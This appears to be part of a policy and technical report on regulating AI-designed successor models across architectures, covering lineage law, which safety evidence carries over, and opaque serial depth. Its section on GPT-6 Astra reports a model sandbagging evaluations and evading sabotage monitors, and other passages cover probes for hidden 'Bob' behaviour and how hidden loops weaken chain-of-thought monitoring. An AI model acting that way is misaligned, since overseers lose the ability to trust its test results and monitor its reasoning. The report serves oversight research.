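A converted model falls between the conditions in these experiments because it starts with its teacher's weights but has different token mixers. It also learns from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text, which can pass on traits openly. The experiments are most relevant to a developer who wants a parent's abilities and tries to filter one of its faults out of the training data. They suggest that filtering would be less reliable if the new model began as a copy of its parent. Close descent from a transformer could therefore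 be a reason for more caution, especially if people have since found a fault in that transformer.

### Lineage in European and New York law

Lawmakers already use a model's lineage, mostly to decide who is responsible for it. As an indicative criterion, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead.

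Conversions fall far below this line. Goldstein and colleagues used less than 0.005% of their teachers' training tokens. Running the teacher during distillation adds computation, but the total is still thousands of times below the line. Even Jet-Nemotron's 400 billion tokens are only about 2% of the 18 trillion used for Qwen2.5. A company could replace every token mixer in a model without becoming the provider of a new model. This may be sensible for assigning legal duties, but the criterion can't be used to detect a change of architecture.

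If a model was made by modifying or fine-tuning other general-purpose models already on the market, the provider lists their names on the EU's documentation form. This entry covers conversions that reuse weights. Read literally, it leaves out a new network trained only to imitate another model's outputs.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, which includes imitation without shared weights. A conversion usually produces a model of the same size, so it would not fit this definition, and a $2,000 conversion would also fall far below the $5 million threshold. New York amended the act in 2026,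 largely to bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 clause serves here as an example of drafting and not as a guide to current requirements.

These rules differ because a model's parent matters for a different reason in each. The New York clause was meant to stop a developer from escaping the law by making a cheaper copy of a dangerous model. Under the example rule, descent from a transformer would benefit the designer, who would therefore have a reason to claim it.

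### Hidden, mixed and long lineages

A designer could claim that a model descends from a transformer after copying only the old model's embeddings and training everything else from scratch, or after spending a few hours training a new architecture to imitate a transformer. The authority would need to set a minimum, such as a share of copied weights. But in most conversions the copied weights keep changing during training, so the authority would also have to decide how much a weight can change before it no longer counts as a copy. If imitation were enough, almost any new language model might qualify, since these models train on web text and text written by transformers is now common there.

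Developers may also want to hide a parent, for example because its licence restricts its use or because it has a known fault. An inspector can compare the weights of two models, and copied matrices that have changed little will look alike. However, a developer can hide the resemblance by reordering the units inside a feed-forward block, and the matching rows and columns of its matrices, without changing what the model computes. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how Nvidia does something similar for a legitimate purpose, permuting the parent model without changing its function before the compression method removes parts of it. An inspector could search for such a reordering, but would first need to suspect the right parent and have its weights.

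Imitation is harder to prove. OPAL's student trains largely on text it generated, so its training data may contain no text from the teacher. The teacher's influence would appear only in the records of the training run.

Many models also derive from more than one earlier model. Llamba-8B had two teachers, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. A designer could also start from a transformer's weights and train them to imitate a recurrent model. Anyone writing a rule would have to decide whether it applied based on the starting weights or the teacher, and the subliminal-learning experiments give some reason to choose the weights.

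A model can also be many generations removed from the original transformer. Nvidia made Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with 74 billion parameters, by shrinking a 120-billion-parameter model that was already one of a series. If each new model kept 90% of its predecessor's weights, only about 35% of the first model's weights would remain after ten generations, and 12% after twenty. An AI system that repeatedly designed its own successor could produce such a series quickly. A rule that permitted every descendant of a transformer would eventually permit designs that kept nothing recognizable of the original. Limiting the rule to direct conversions would let a designer replace all the attention layers at once but forbid the next model in the series, even if that model changed only one layer.

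## Which safety evidence carries over from one architecture to the next

Under a safety-evidence test, a successor falls under the same rule as its predecessor if the methods people used to judge the predecessor still give trustworthy results, regardless of the successor's parts or ancestry. Some of these methods depend on the architecture much more than others, so a new token mixer can make one useless without affecting another.

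### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test grades how a model responds to prompts or tasks without examining its internals, so it works equally well for a transformer, a hybrid or a purely recurrent model. The old results don't carry over to a new model, though, because they describe one set of weights. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra afresh even though it had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, it drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent.

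A new token mixer can also cause failures that the old tests are too short to reveal. QRWKV6-7B, for example, still did well on MMLU after its conversion but had lost nearly all its recall in long texts. A short safety test might show that such a model obeys an instruction not to delete files, but testers would have to run the test with 30,000 tokens of server logs to learn whether it still obeys after reading that much. The same applies to a model with windowed attention in every layer.

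When a new model behaves differently, testers will often struggle to tell whether the architecture is the cause. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) compares four hybrids with their closest non-hybrid relatives. The hybrids are generally stronger, but most were also released later, and it is unknown how Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's training relates to its predecessor's. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are an exception because Ai2 matched their training. An authority can approve or reject a finished model without knowing the cause of its behaviour, but it needs to know the cause to predict how the next model will behave.

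### Steering and probing recurrent models

Some methods read or change a model's activations, the vectors it computes internally. Most use the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV models also have. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three of these methods on recurrent models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. The researchers collected pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour (such as flattering the user) and one that doesn't, and took the average difference at a layer $\ell$:

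$$s_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}\right]$$

Adding multiples of this vector changed the probability of each of seven behaviours by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model. The largest change was 0.20 in BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. Steering had little or no effect on flattery or refusals in either model.

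A recurrent state gives researchers a second place to intervene, besides the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of difference from the state and added it once, just before RWKV began its answer. A vector for "use French" made the model tell a story in French about a dog. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the effects were not additive.

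The tuned lens trains a small linear map for each layer to turn that layer's residual vector into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

The most safety-relevant experiment concerned hidden knowledge. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the residual stream, on easy Alice questions, then tested whether the probes could recover the correct answer to hard Bob questions. A second test measured whether unusual probe outputs could reveal that the model was in its "Bob" mode. In both, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

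| Type of probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, transformer | "Bob" mode, Mamba | "Bob" mode, transformer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrasting pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The probes recovered the correct answer somewhat more reliably from Mamba, while the detector worked slightly better on the transformer. (The paper's summary table lists 0.52 for the last probe on the transformer, but the paper's individual task scores average 0.71.) These are averages, and the results varied widely by task. On Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on one task and 0.49 on another, so a method that transfers well on average can fail completely on a particular task.

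The experiments show that methods that read the residual stream can still work when a recurrent state replaces softmax attention, but they don't cover the most recent designs. The RWKV versions tested predate the one that resembles the delta rule, and Paulo and colleagues left out a hybrid because it contained attention. Any probe also has to be retrained for each new model, since the same direction can mean different things in different models' residual streams.

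### Features and circuits

Probes can show that a model represents something, but not how the model computes it. To learn how, researchers look for circuits, groups of components that perform a task together. *Towards Universality* (2024) used circuit methods, which Paulo and colleagues did not test, to compare Mamba with a transformer. The researchers first used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, ideally with one meaning each, and measured how similar the two models' features were. They then analysed circuits in Mamba and found that their structure was analogous to that of transformer circuits, with some differences. The circuit comparison was qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than the probe scores.

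In hybrids, researchers have to follow a circuit through both kinds of layer. Retrieval fell to zero when Michalak and Abreu switched off softmax attention in three hybrids, but *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that linear attention helps determine what the softmax layers retrieve. In the earlier example of the invoice number, a softmax head finds the number, but the three linear layers below it help to build the query. An inspector who examined only the softmax head would see which number it retrieved, but not why it retrieved that one.

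The same study found that both the representation and the computation behind it transfer between Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, so an explanation may be reusable after a change of linear layer. In larger models, however, the computation is spread over several blocks, so an explanation from a small hybrid may be incomplete for a large one.

### What can replace an attention map

A softmax head computes a weight for each token it can access, and researchers can plot these weights as a map of the tokens it drew on. Grouped-query and latent attention preserve this map because every head still has its own weights, but they make some experiments coarser. For example, changing a stored key in a group of eight heads alters the scores of all eight.

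Sliding windows and compression make attention maps less informative. With a sliding window, a recent token may carry information from much older text. With compression, a single entry in DeepSeek-V4-Flash may stand for 128 tokens.

A recurrent layer has no attention map because it multiplies the query by its state without computing a weight for each earlier token. For plain linear attention and Mamba-2, a researcher can calculate these weights from saved queries, keys and decays, as in the three-token example of Mamba-2. The weights can be negative or greater than one, so they are not shares of a total.

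The delta rule makes reconstruction harder. Unrolling the update for Gated DeltaNet gives token $i$ the weight

$$a_{t,i} = \beta_i\, k_i^{\top} A_{i+1} A_{i+2} \cdots A_t\, q_t, \qquad A_j = \alpha_j \left(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^{\top}\right)$$

Every token after $i$ contributes a matrix to this product. A weight near zero can therefore mean that the query never matched the token or that later writes erased what the token wrote. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to calculate the weight after each intermediate write.

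Researchers can also remove one token's write from the state, rerun the rest of the text, and measure how much the answer changes. This works on any recurrent layer and gives causal evidence, but it takes a separate run for each token or group of tokens. It also measures only the total effect, not how the effect passed from one state update to the next.

### Measuring how much a model can compute without writing

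The argument for monitoring written reasoning depends on how much a model can compute before it has to write something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can run between one piece of readable text and the next.

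To calculate it, they break the model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time and count once. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added together first, then two pairs of results, then the last two. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. This is why a longer context hardly increases the depth of a transformer. For Gemma 3 27B, with $T$ tokens, the bound is

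$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. At full context length, it comes to 11,662, compared with 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B. These are upper bounds, since nobody knows how to find the shortest equivalent computation for a whole model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a more precise version at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They allow each step to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which reduces the figure for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954. Depths are therefore comparable only if the same definition was used for both. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of width $d$ and $S$ tokens, their approximation is

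$$\text{depth} \approx L \left(4 \lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

The example model, with full softmax attention, has a depth of about 64 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,504. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that ordinary scaling multiplies depth by about 1.22 a year.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable text. Sheffield and colleagues accept tokens if the model first learned their meaning from human-understandable material and developers haven't since turned them into a code for something else. They still accept the tokens if later training garbles the chain of thought. This definition lets a developer calculate the depth before training, but a model with a low depth can still write reasoning that nobody understands. The depth limits how much reasoning can stay hidden between tokens, but checking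 whether the tokens are informative requires a separate test.

### Why linear recurrence adds only moderate depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for recurrent networks grows with the number of tokens, because older designs use nonlinear updates that must run in order. At 13 steps per update, 131,072 tokens would produce a chain of about 1.7 million sequential steps.

This might suggest that Mamba and Gated DeltaNet are equally difficult to monitor, but their updates are linear in the state. Each has the form $S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + B_t$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend only on the layer's input. Two such updates combine into one:

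$$S_2 = \left(S_0 A_1 + B_1\right) A_2 + B_2 = S_0 \left(A_1 A_2\right) + \left(B_1 A_2 + B_2\right)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a single update. A computer can therefore combine tokens 1 and 2 while it combines 3 and 4, then combine the results, and so on. For 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds. With Mamba's decays, each round takes only a few steps. With the delta rule, each round multiplies 128-by-128 matrices, which takes about eight steps, or about 136 for all 17 rounds.

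Sheffield and colleagues classify Mamba and DeltaNet as moderate increases in depth. Their measure depends on the function, not on how software computes it, so it doesn't matter that the usual software still processes tokens one at a time during generation. They consider Kimi K3 somewhat concerning because Kimi Delta Attention gives it more depth than an ordinary transformer of its size, but probably less concerning than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

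This shows how far a chain of delta-rule writes can bypass the written text, which was the earlier objection to the delta rule. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, like a transformer, can send a late layer's result back to an early layer only through written text.

Even a moderate increase in expressive power may reduce how much a model has to write to solve a task. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that hybrids can solve some tasks that transformers can't when both are limited to a scratchpad that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Unlike the state-tracking result for Olmo Hybrid, this proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. It covers specially constructed tasks and a restricted form of attention, so it doesn't show that hybrids write less in ordinary use.

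### Hidden loops can use softmax throughout

Some designs send late results back to early layers. COCONUT, a 2024 design from Meta, feeds the model's final internal vector back into the first layer in place of a written token. With 1,000 such steps, the depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. Looped models run the same layers several times before each token. If they repeat the whole stack, they multiply the depth by the number of passes. If layers at different depths also share a KV cache, late results can reach earlier layers at the next token, and the depth grows with the length of the text.

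None of these designs requires linear attention. The table applies Sheffield and colleagues' approximation to the example model, with a rough estimate for the delta-rule layers:

| Version of the example model | Softmax share | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 64 softmax layers | 100% | 5,500 |
| 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 softmax layers | 25% | 11,000 |
| 64 softmax layers, all run twice | 100% | 11,000 |
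| 64 softmax layers, with 1,000 hidden reasoning steps | 100% | 5,500,000 |

A rule that required softmax attention in every layer would forbid the hybrid and permit the model with by far the most hidden reasoning. A designer can adopt fixed-size memory without hidden loops, and vice versa.

A limit on depth would also wrongly count harmless steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep because it runs a normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. This adds about 12,200 steps, but each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't carry out dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat the high depth as a flaw in their definition.

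Depth is only a proxy for monitorability, which is how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, for example, found no evidence that looped models are less monitorable in general.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its monitorability had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

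These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But undetected underperformance also makes those other tests less reliable, because behavioural results can be trusted only if the model isn't manipulating them.

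OpenAI's overview mentions no architectural change, but the technology publication The Information had reported earlier that week that part of Astra uses looped layers. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues responded that OpenAI had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki promised more details later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a post in which Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In November, Sheffield and colleagues were still relying on press reports for the claim that Astra is looped.

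Whether looping contributed to the decline is disputed. Pachocki said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka argued that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought. Reusing them adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding ordinary layers would, so a larger model could have the same effect. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause is unclear but that greater depth may have been a significant factor. They note that OpenAI's previous models may have been no deeper than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors without contradicting Pachocki's statement.

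Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Looped models can reportedly match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation, so other developers have a strong reason to adopt and extend the technique. The same incentive would apply to an AI system that designs its successor for efficiency, and a rule that permits only transformers would not stop it from using the technique.

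### Evidence by architectural step

The table is based on the experiments and on what follows from the mathematics of each layer. "Not checked" means the studies described above did not cover that combination, though other tests may exist.

| Evidence | Shared or compressed keys and values | Windows and sparse attention | Plain linear attention and Mamba | Delta-rule layers | Hidden loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
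| Behavioural tests | Rerun | Rerun, including long texts | Rerun, including long texts | Rerun, including long texts | Rerun |
| Steering, tuned lens and probes | Not checked | Not checked | Worked on Mamba and early RWKV, with retraining | Not checked | Not checked |
| Features and circuits | Not checked | Not checked | Analogous circuit structure in Mamba | Some findings transfer between Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 hybrids | Not checked |
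| Attention maps | Intact | Intact for stored entries, but older or merged tokens are hard to separate | Absent, but weights can be calculated for linear attention and Mamba-2 | Absent, and calculated weights depend on later writes | One map per pass if the layers use softmax |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Depth nearly unchanged | Depth nearly unchanged | Moderately weaker for Mamba, by depth | Moderately weaker, by depth | Potentially much weaker, depending on the number of loops |

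## Rules that ask for new evidence instead of naming an architecture

A safety-evidence test would turn this kind of comparison into a rule. The example rule would then read:

> An AI system that designs its successor may change the architecture only if the safety evidence for the current system still applies to the successor or new evidence has replaced it.

The European Union already has a roughly similar provision, which lets companies skip some safety checks when a new model closely resembles one they have assessed.

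### When the EU treats a new model as similarly safe

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. Companies that voluntarily sign it can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and IBM among the signatories, but not Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which developed many of the designs discussed here.

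The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text, including an appendix on comparing models. A provider first needs a "safe reference model", which either was on the market before the Code came out or has passed a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The provider must have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

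The provider also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its relevant architectural details. Under the Code, a provider is assumed to have this visibility into its own models, and into any other model if it has the weights and everything else a full assessment would require. A competitor's closed model would therefore rarely qualify.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, if three conditions hold:

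1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk. Minor increases don't matter if they don't materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

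These conditions do not mention architecture. Elsewhere in the chapter, it is mostly something to report. Providers must describe a model's architecture and how it differs from their other models. They must also tell the AI Office about changes that materially affect how risk should be managed. The examples include much more efficient new architectures and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

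A provider that meets the conditions for a risk doesn't need independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, and doesn't have to give such evaluators free access afterwards. If the conditions hold for every risk identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. It still has to run its own evaluations and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the checks it skipped.

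The second condition would make the provision less useful for the example rule. An AI system would normally design its successor to be more capable, so the successor would fail the condition and need the full assessment. The provision is better suited to cheaper versions of existing models, such as a hybrid made by converting a transformer.

Lower scores also don't guarantee that a model is as safe as its parent. QRWKV6-7B, the converted model that lost nearly all its recall in long texts, would easily meet the second condition because it scored below its parent. Yet it might lose a safety instruction that its parent would have retained. The third condition would exclude it only if the provider knew about the loss of recall.

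### METR's template for developers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which a developer could adapt to follow the Code. The draft adds "architectural" differences to the third condition, along with differences in deployment. A developer that replaced softmax layers with Gated DeltaNet would have to consider whether the change could materially raise a risk. If the developer foresaw no such increase, the model could still qualify.

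For models that qualify, the developer promises lighter evaluations, less external testing and simpler reports. It also promises to keep watching for unexpected behaviour and to fully assess any risk for which the models are not similar.

The template has a separate provision for models that could sabotage the developer's own safety work. The developer would avoid building frontier models whose architecture lets them reason in internal vectors that nobody can monitor. If competition made such a model necessary, the developer would disclose its capabilities and risks and develop ways to monitor it. This exception is broad because the developer decides when competition makes the model necessary. METR notes that the template is not necessarily its ideal framework.

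### Four changes to the example model

Suppose an authority approved the multi-head version of the example model based on four kinds of evidence: behavioural tests, probes that detect when the model gives an answer it internally represents as wrong, attention maps that show which instructions the model used, and a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. The authority also recorded the model's opaque serial depth, about 5,500 steps.

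The first proposed successor uses grouped-query attention with eight groups. Its depth stays the same because the approximation depends only on the number of layers, the width of the vectors and the length of the text. Attention maps work as before. But the weights are new, so the authority needs new behavioural tests, retrained probes and a check that the monitor still catches what it did before. Researchers also have to repeat any experiment that altered one head's stored keys, because eight heads now share them.

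The second successor uses sparse attention, with an indexer that selects 2,048 tokens for each query. The indexer can select every token in a shorter prompt, so the safety tests need long texts with an instruction near the beginning. Testers should also try filler written to score highly with the indexer, since an attacker might use it to keep the instruction from being selected. Only the indexer's scores can show why it left a token out, because an attention map covers only the selected tokens.

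The third successor is a hybrid with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 softmax layers. Three quarters of the attention maps disappear, and repeating old tests can't replace them. Researchers could instead remove individual writes from the recurrent states, but they would first have to show that this identifies the instructions a model relied on at least as reliably as the maps did. The probes also need more than retraining, because the earlier experiments on recurrent models did not include delta-rule layers. Depth roughly doubles, to about 11,000, so the authority should test the monitor on tasks that the old model could solve only by writing out its reasoning. If the hybrid can solve them without writing out its reasoning, the old results for the monitor no longer apply.

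In METR's format, the developer might record the hybrid like this:

Gated DeltaNet replaces softmax attention in 48 of the model's 64 layers, so attention maps from those layers are no longer available as evidence about the risk of loss of control. Write-removal tests are the proposed replacement, but they have not yet been validated. Until they are, the model does not qualify as similarly safe.

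The fourth successor keeps softmax attention in all 64 layers but can take 1,000 hidden reasoning steps before it writes a token, which gives it a depth of about 5.5 million. Behavioural test results hold only for the numbers of hidden steps the testers tried, and an operator may be able to change that number. The monitor could miss nearly all of a long chain of reasoning. Researchers would need a reliable method for reading the hidden steps to replace it, and the authority should refuse approval until they have one. If the developer limited the model to running its layers twice, its depth would be about the same as the hybrid's, and the authority could test the monitor in the same way.

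| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to repeat | Evidence to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head to grouped-query | Depth, and the method for reading attention maps | Behavioural tests, probes, monitor check, experiments on stored keys | None |
| Full to sparse | The method for reading maps of selected tokens | Behavioural tests on long texts, probes, monitor check, depth calculation | Explanations of why the model ignored a token |
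| Softmax to three-to-one hybrid | The method for reading maps in 16 layers | Behavioural tests on long texts, probes, monitor check on harder tasks, depth calculation | Attention maps in 48 layers |
| Softmax with 1,000 hidden steps | The method for reading maps, one pass at a time | Behavioural tests at every permitted number of steps, probes, depth calculation | The chain-of-thought monitor |

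The safety-evidence test is therefore more lenient toward the hybrid than toward the hidden loop. It also gives the developer a reason to produce the missing evidence, whereas under the original rule no research could make a forbidden design acceptable.

### A treaty that restricts improvements

A rule can also avoid defining a transformer by restricting AI progress in general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that does this. Article VIII restricts research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop it. It covers machine learning and any other approach to AI, and names no architecture. A technical body would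 decide which restricted research to ban and which to monitor, and could revise the categories as the field changed.

New architectures are part of the reason for the restriction. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry that another gain of this size could come with little warning.

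The wording determines how much of the research on attention the treaty would cover. Grouped-query attention mainly saves memory when a model runs, so it probably falls outside the treaty's Article VIII, and Kimi Linear's 1.16-fold saving in training computation is hardly dramatic. But the version of Article VIII on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. That would include grouped-query attention, latent attention and nearly every other design that engineers adopted to shrink the cache.

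The treaty still relies partly on a list. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, which may use only whitelisted techniques. The whitelist names individual components and the technical body can update it, so the body would have to decide whether to admit Kimi Delta Attention, for example.

Conversions could escape the whitelist because they are so cheap. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the teacher takes about two more. At 700 million tokens, converting a 72-billion-parameter model by the RADLADS method therefore takes about

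$$8 \times \left(72 \times 10^{9}\right) \times \left(7 \times 10^{8}\right) \approx 4 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, or 4% of the lower threshold. Counted as a separate run, it would need no approval under the training limits, even though it replaces every attention layer. The authority would have to rely on the research restrictions to stop it.

Enforcing those restrictions would be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He suggests that inspectors instead review the code for large training runs, since people who make a discovery in secret will often need a large, monitored cluster to exploit it.

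National law may also limit how freely an agency can redraw the categories. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) recommends that the United States avoid blanket research bans, which could count as prior restraint (a government ban on speech before publication). He argues that restrictions should focus on direct, immediate and irreparable threats to public safety, and that the agency would need wide latitude to impose them. A safety-evidence test raises the prior-restraint problem less directly if it controls which models a company may train or use and leaves researchers free to publish.

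### Thresholds that count computation

Compute thresholds ignore architecture. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and California's law on frontier models uses $10^{26}$. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest, argues that efficient designs can fall below these thresholds while posing similar risks. Its examples include state-space models, mixture of experts, models that reason in hidden states, and Griffin, a Google DeepMind hybrid of recurrence and local attention. The paper reports that Griffin performed about as well as transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

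The size of this gap depends on which efficiency figure is right. If a hybrid needs 1.16 times less computation, as in Kimi Linear's matched comparison, then a model that would take $10^{25}$ operations with full attention takes about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ as a hybrid. Only models just above the threshold would fall below it. With a sixfold saving, far more would. The matched figure is better evidence about the token mixer, but general progress probably matters more than either figure. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year.

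Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also warn that compute thresholds may push developers away from transformers and towards designs that need less computation. Such thresholds could thus encourage the designs that the example rule forbids. Legislators have anticipated some of these problems. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and California must review its definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027.

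A training-compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers need attention, because developers can estimate the computation before training starts. But it can't be used to detect a change of token mixer. A model converted after training stays on the same side of the threshold unless it was already very close to it, even if the earlier evidence about the model no longer applies.

### Who pays for the judgement, and who chooses the comparison

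Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute thresholds but still want clear criteria. They argue that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The safety-evidence test has this weakness. Two reviewers could disagree about whether write-removal tests adequately replace attention maps, and a developer may have spent millions on training before learning the answer.

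The work also takes time and skilled staff. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be subject to these obligations.

Case-by-case review is feasible with so few companies, and a change such as grouped-query attention mostly requires testers to rerun existing tests. Changes that invalidate existing evidence require more work, but someone would have to do that research anyway to know whether the model was safe. But an AI system might propose successors much faster than people can evaluate them. The authority would then have to limit how many it considered, and the developer would have to wait.

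Providers may also choose comparisons that favour them, since under the Code they pick both the reference model and the benchmarks. A provider that concludes the models are similar no longer needs the outside evaluators who might have disagreed. The AI Office receives the provider's justification, but reading it is a weaker check than testing the model.

An authority could remove much of this freedom by always using the current system as the reference and choosing the tests itself. It would also have to guard against models deliberately underperforming, because low scores help a model qualify as similarly safe. The Code requires testing methods that reduce this risk, but OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to evade monitoring. If the AI system that designs the successor also helps test it, people outside the project should run at least the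 decisive tests.

### Small changes in a long chain

An authority that compares each model only with its predecessor can approve, in small steps, a large change that it would not approve all at once. Suppose opaque depth grows by 10% with each generation, and the authority considers each increase minor. After 20 generations, the depth has gone from about 5,500 to 37,000, more than twice the highest figure that Sheffield and colleagues found in any open reasoning model.

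US medical-device regulation has had this problem for decades. Under the 510(k) procedure, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain that can go back to devices sold before the procedure began in 1976.

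*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL hip implant. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Its ancestry included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) had already concluded that clearance by comparison generally doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective, because the original predicates may never have been assessed. It recommended replacing the procedure but did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe.

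The Code has a similar starting point, because models on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment. But it is stricter when a reference model later loses its status. Providers then have six months to find a new reference for each model that relied on it or complete the checks that model skipped, whereas a medical device can still serve as a predicate after its manufacturer voluntarily recalls it. It is unclear from the appendix whether a model that skipped some checks can become a reference for the next one. If it can, providers could build chains like those of medical devices.

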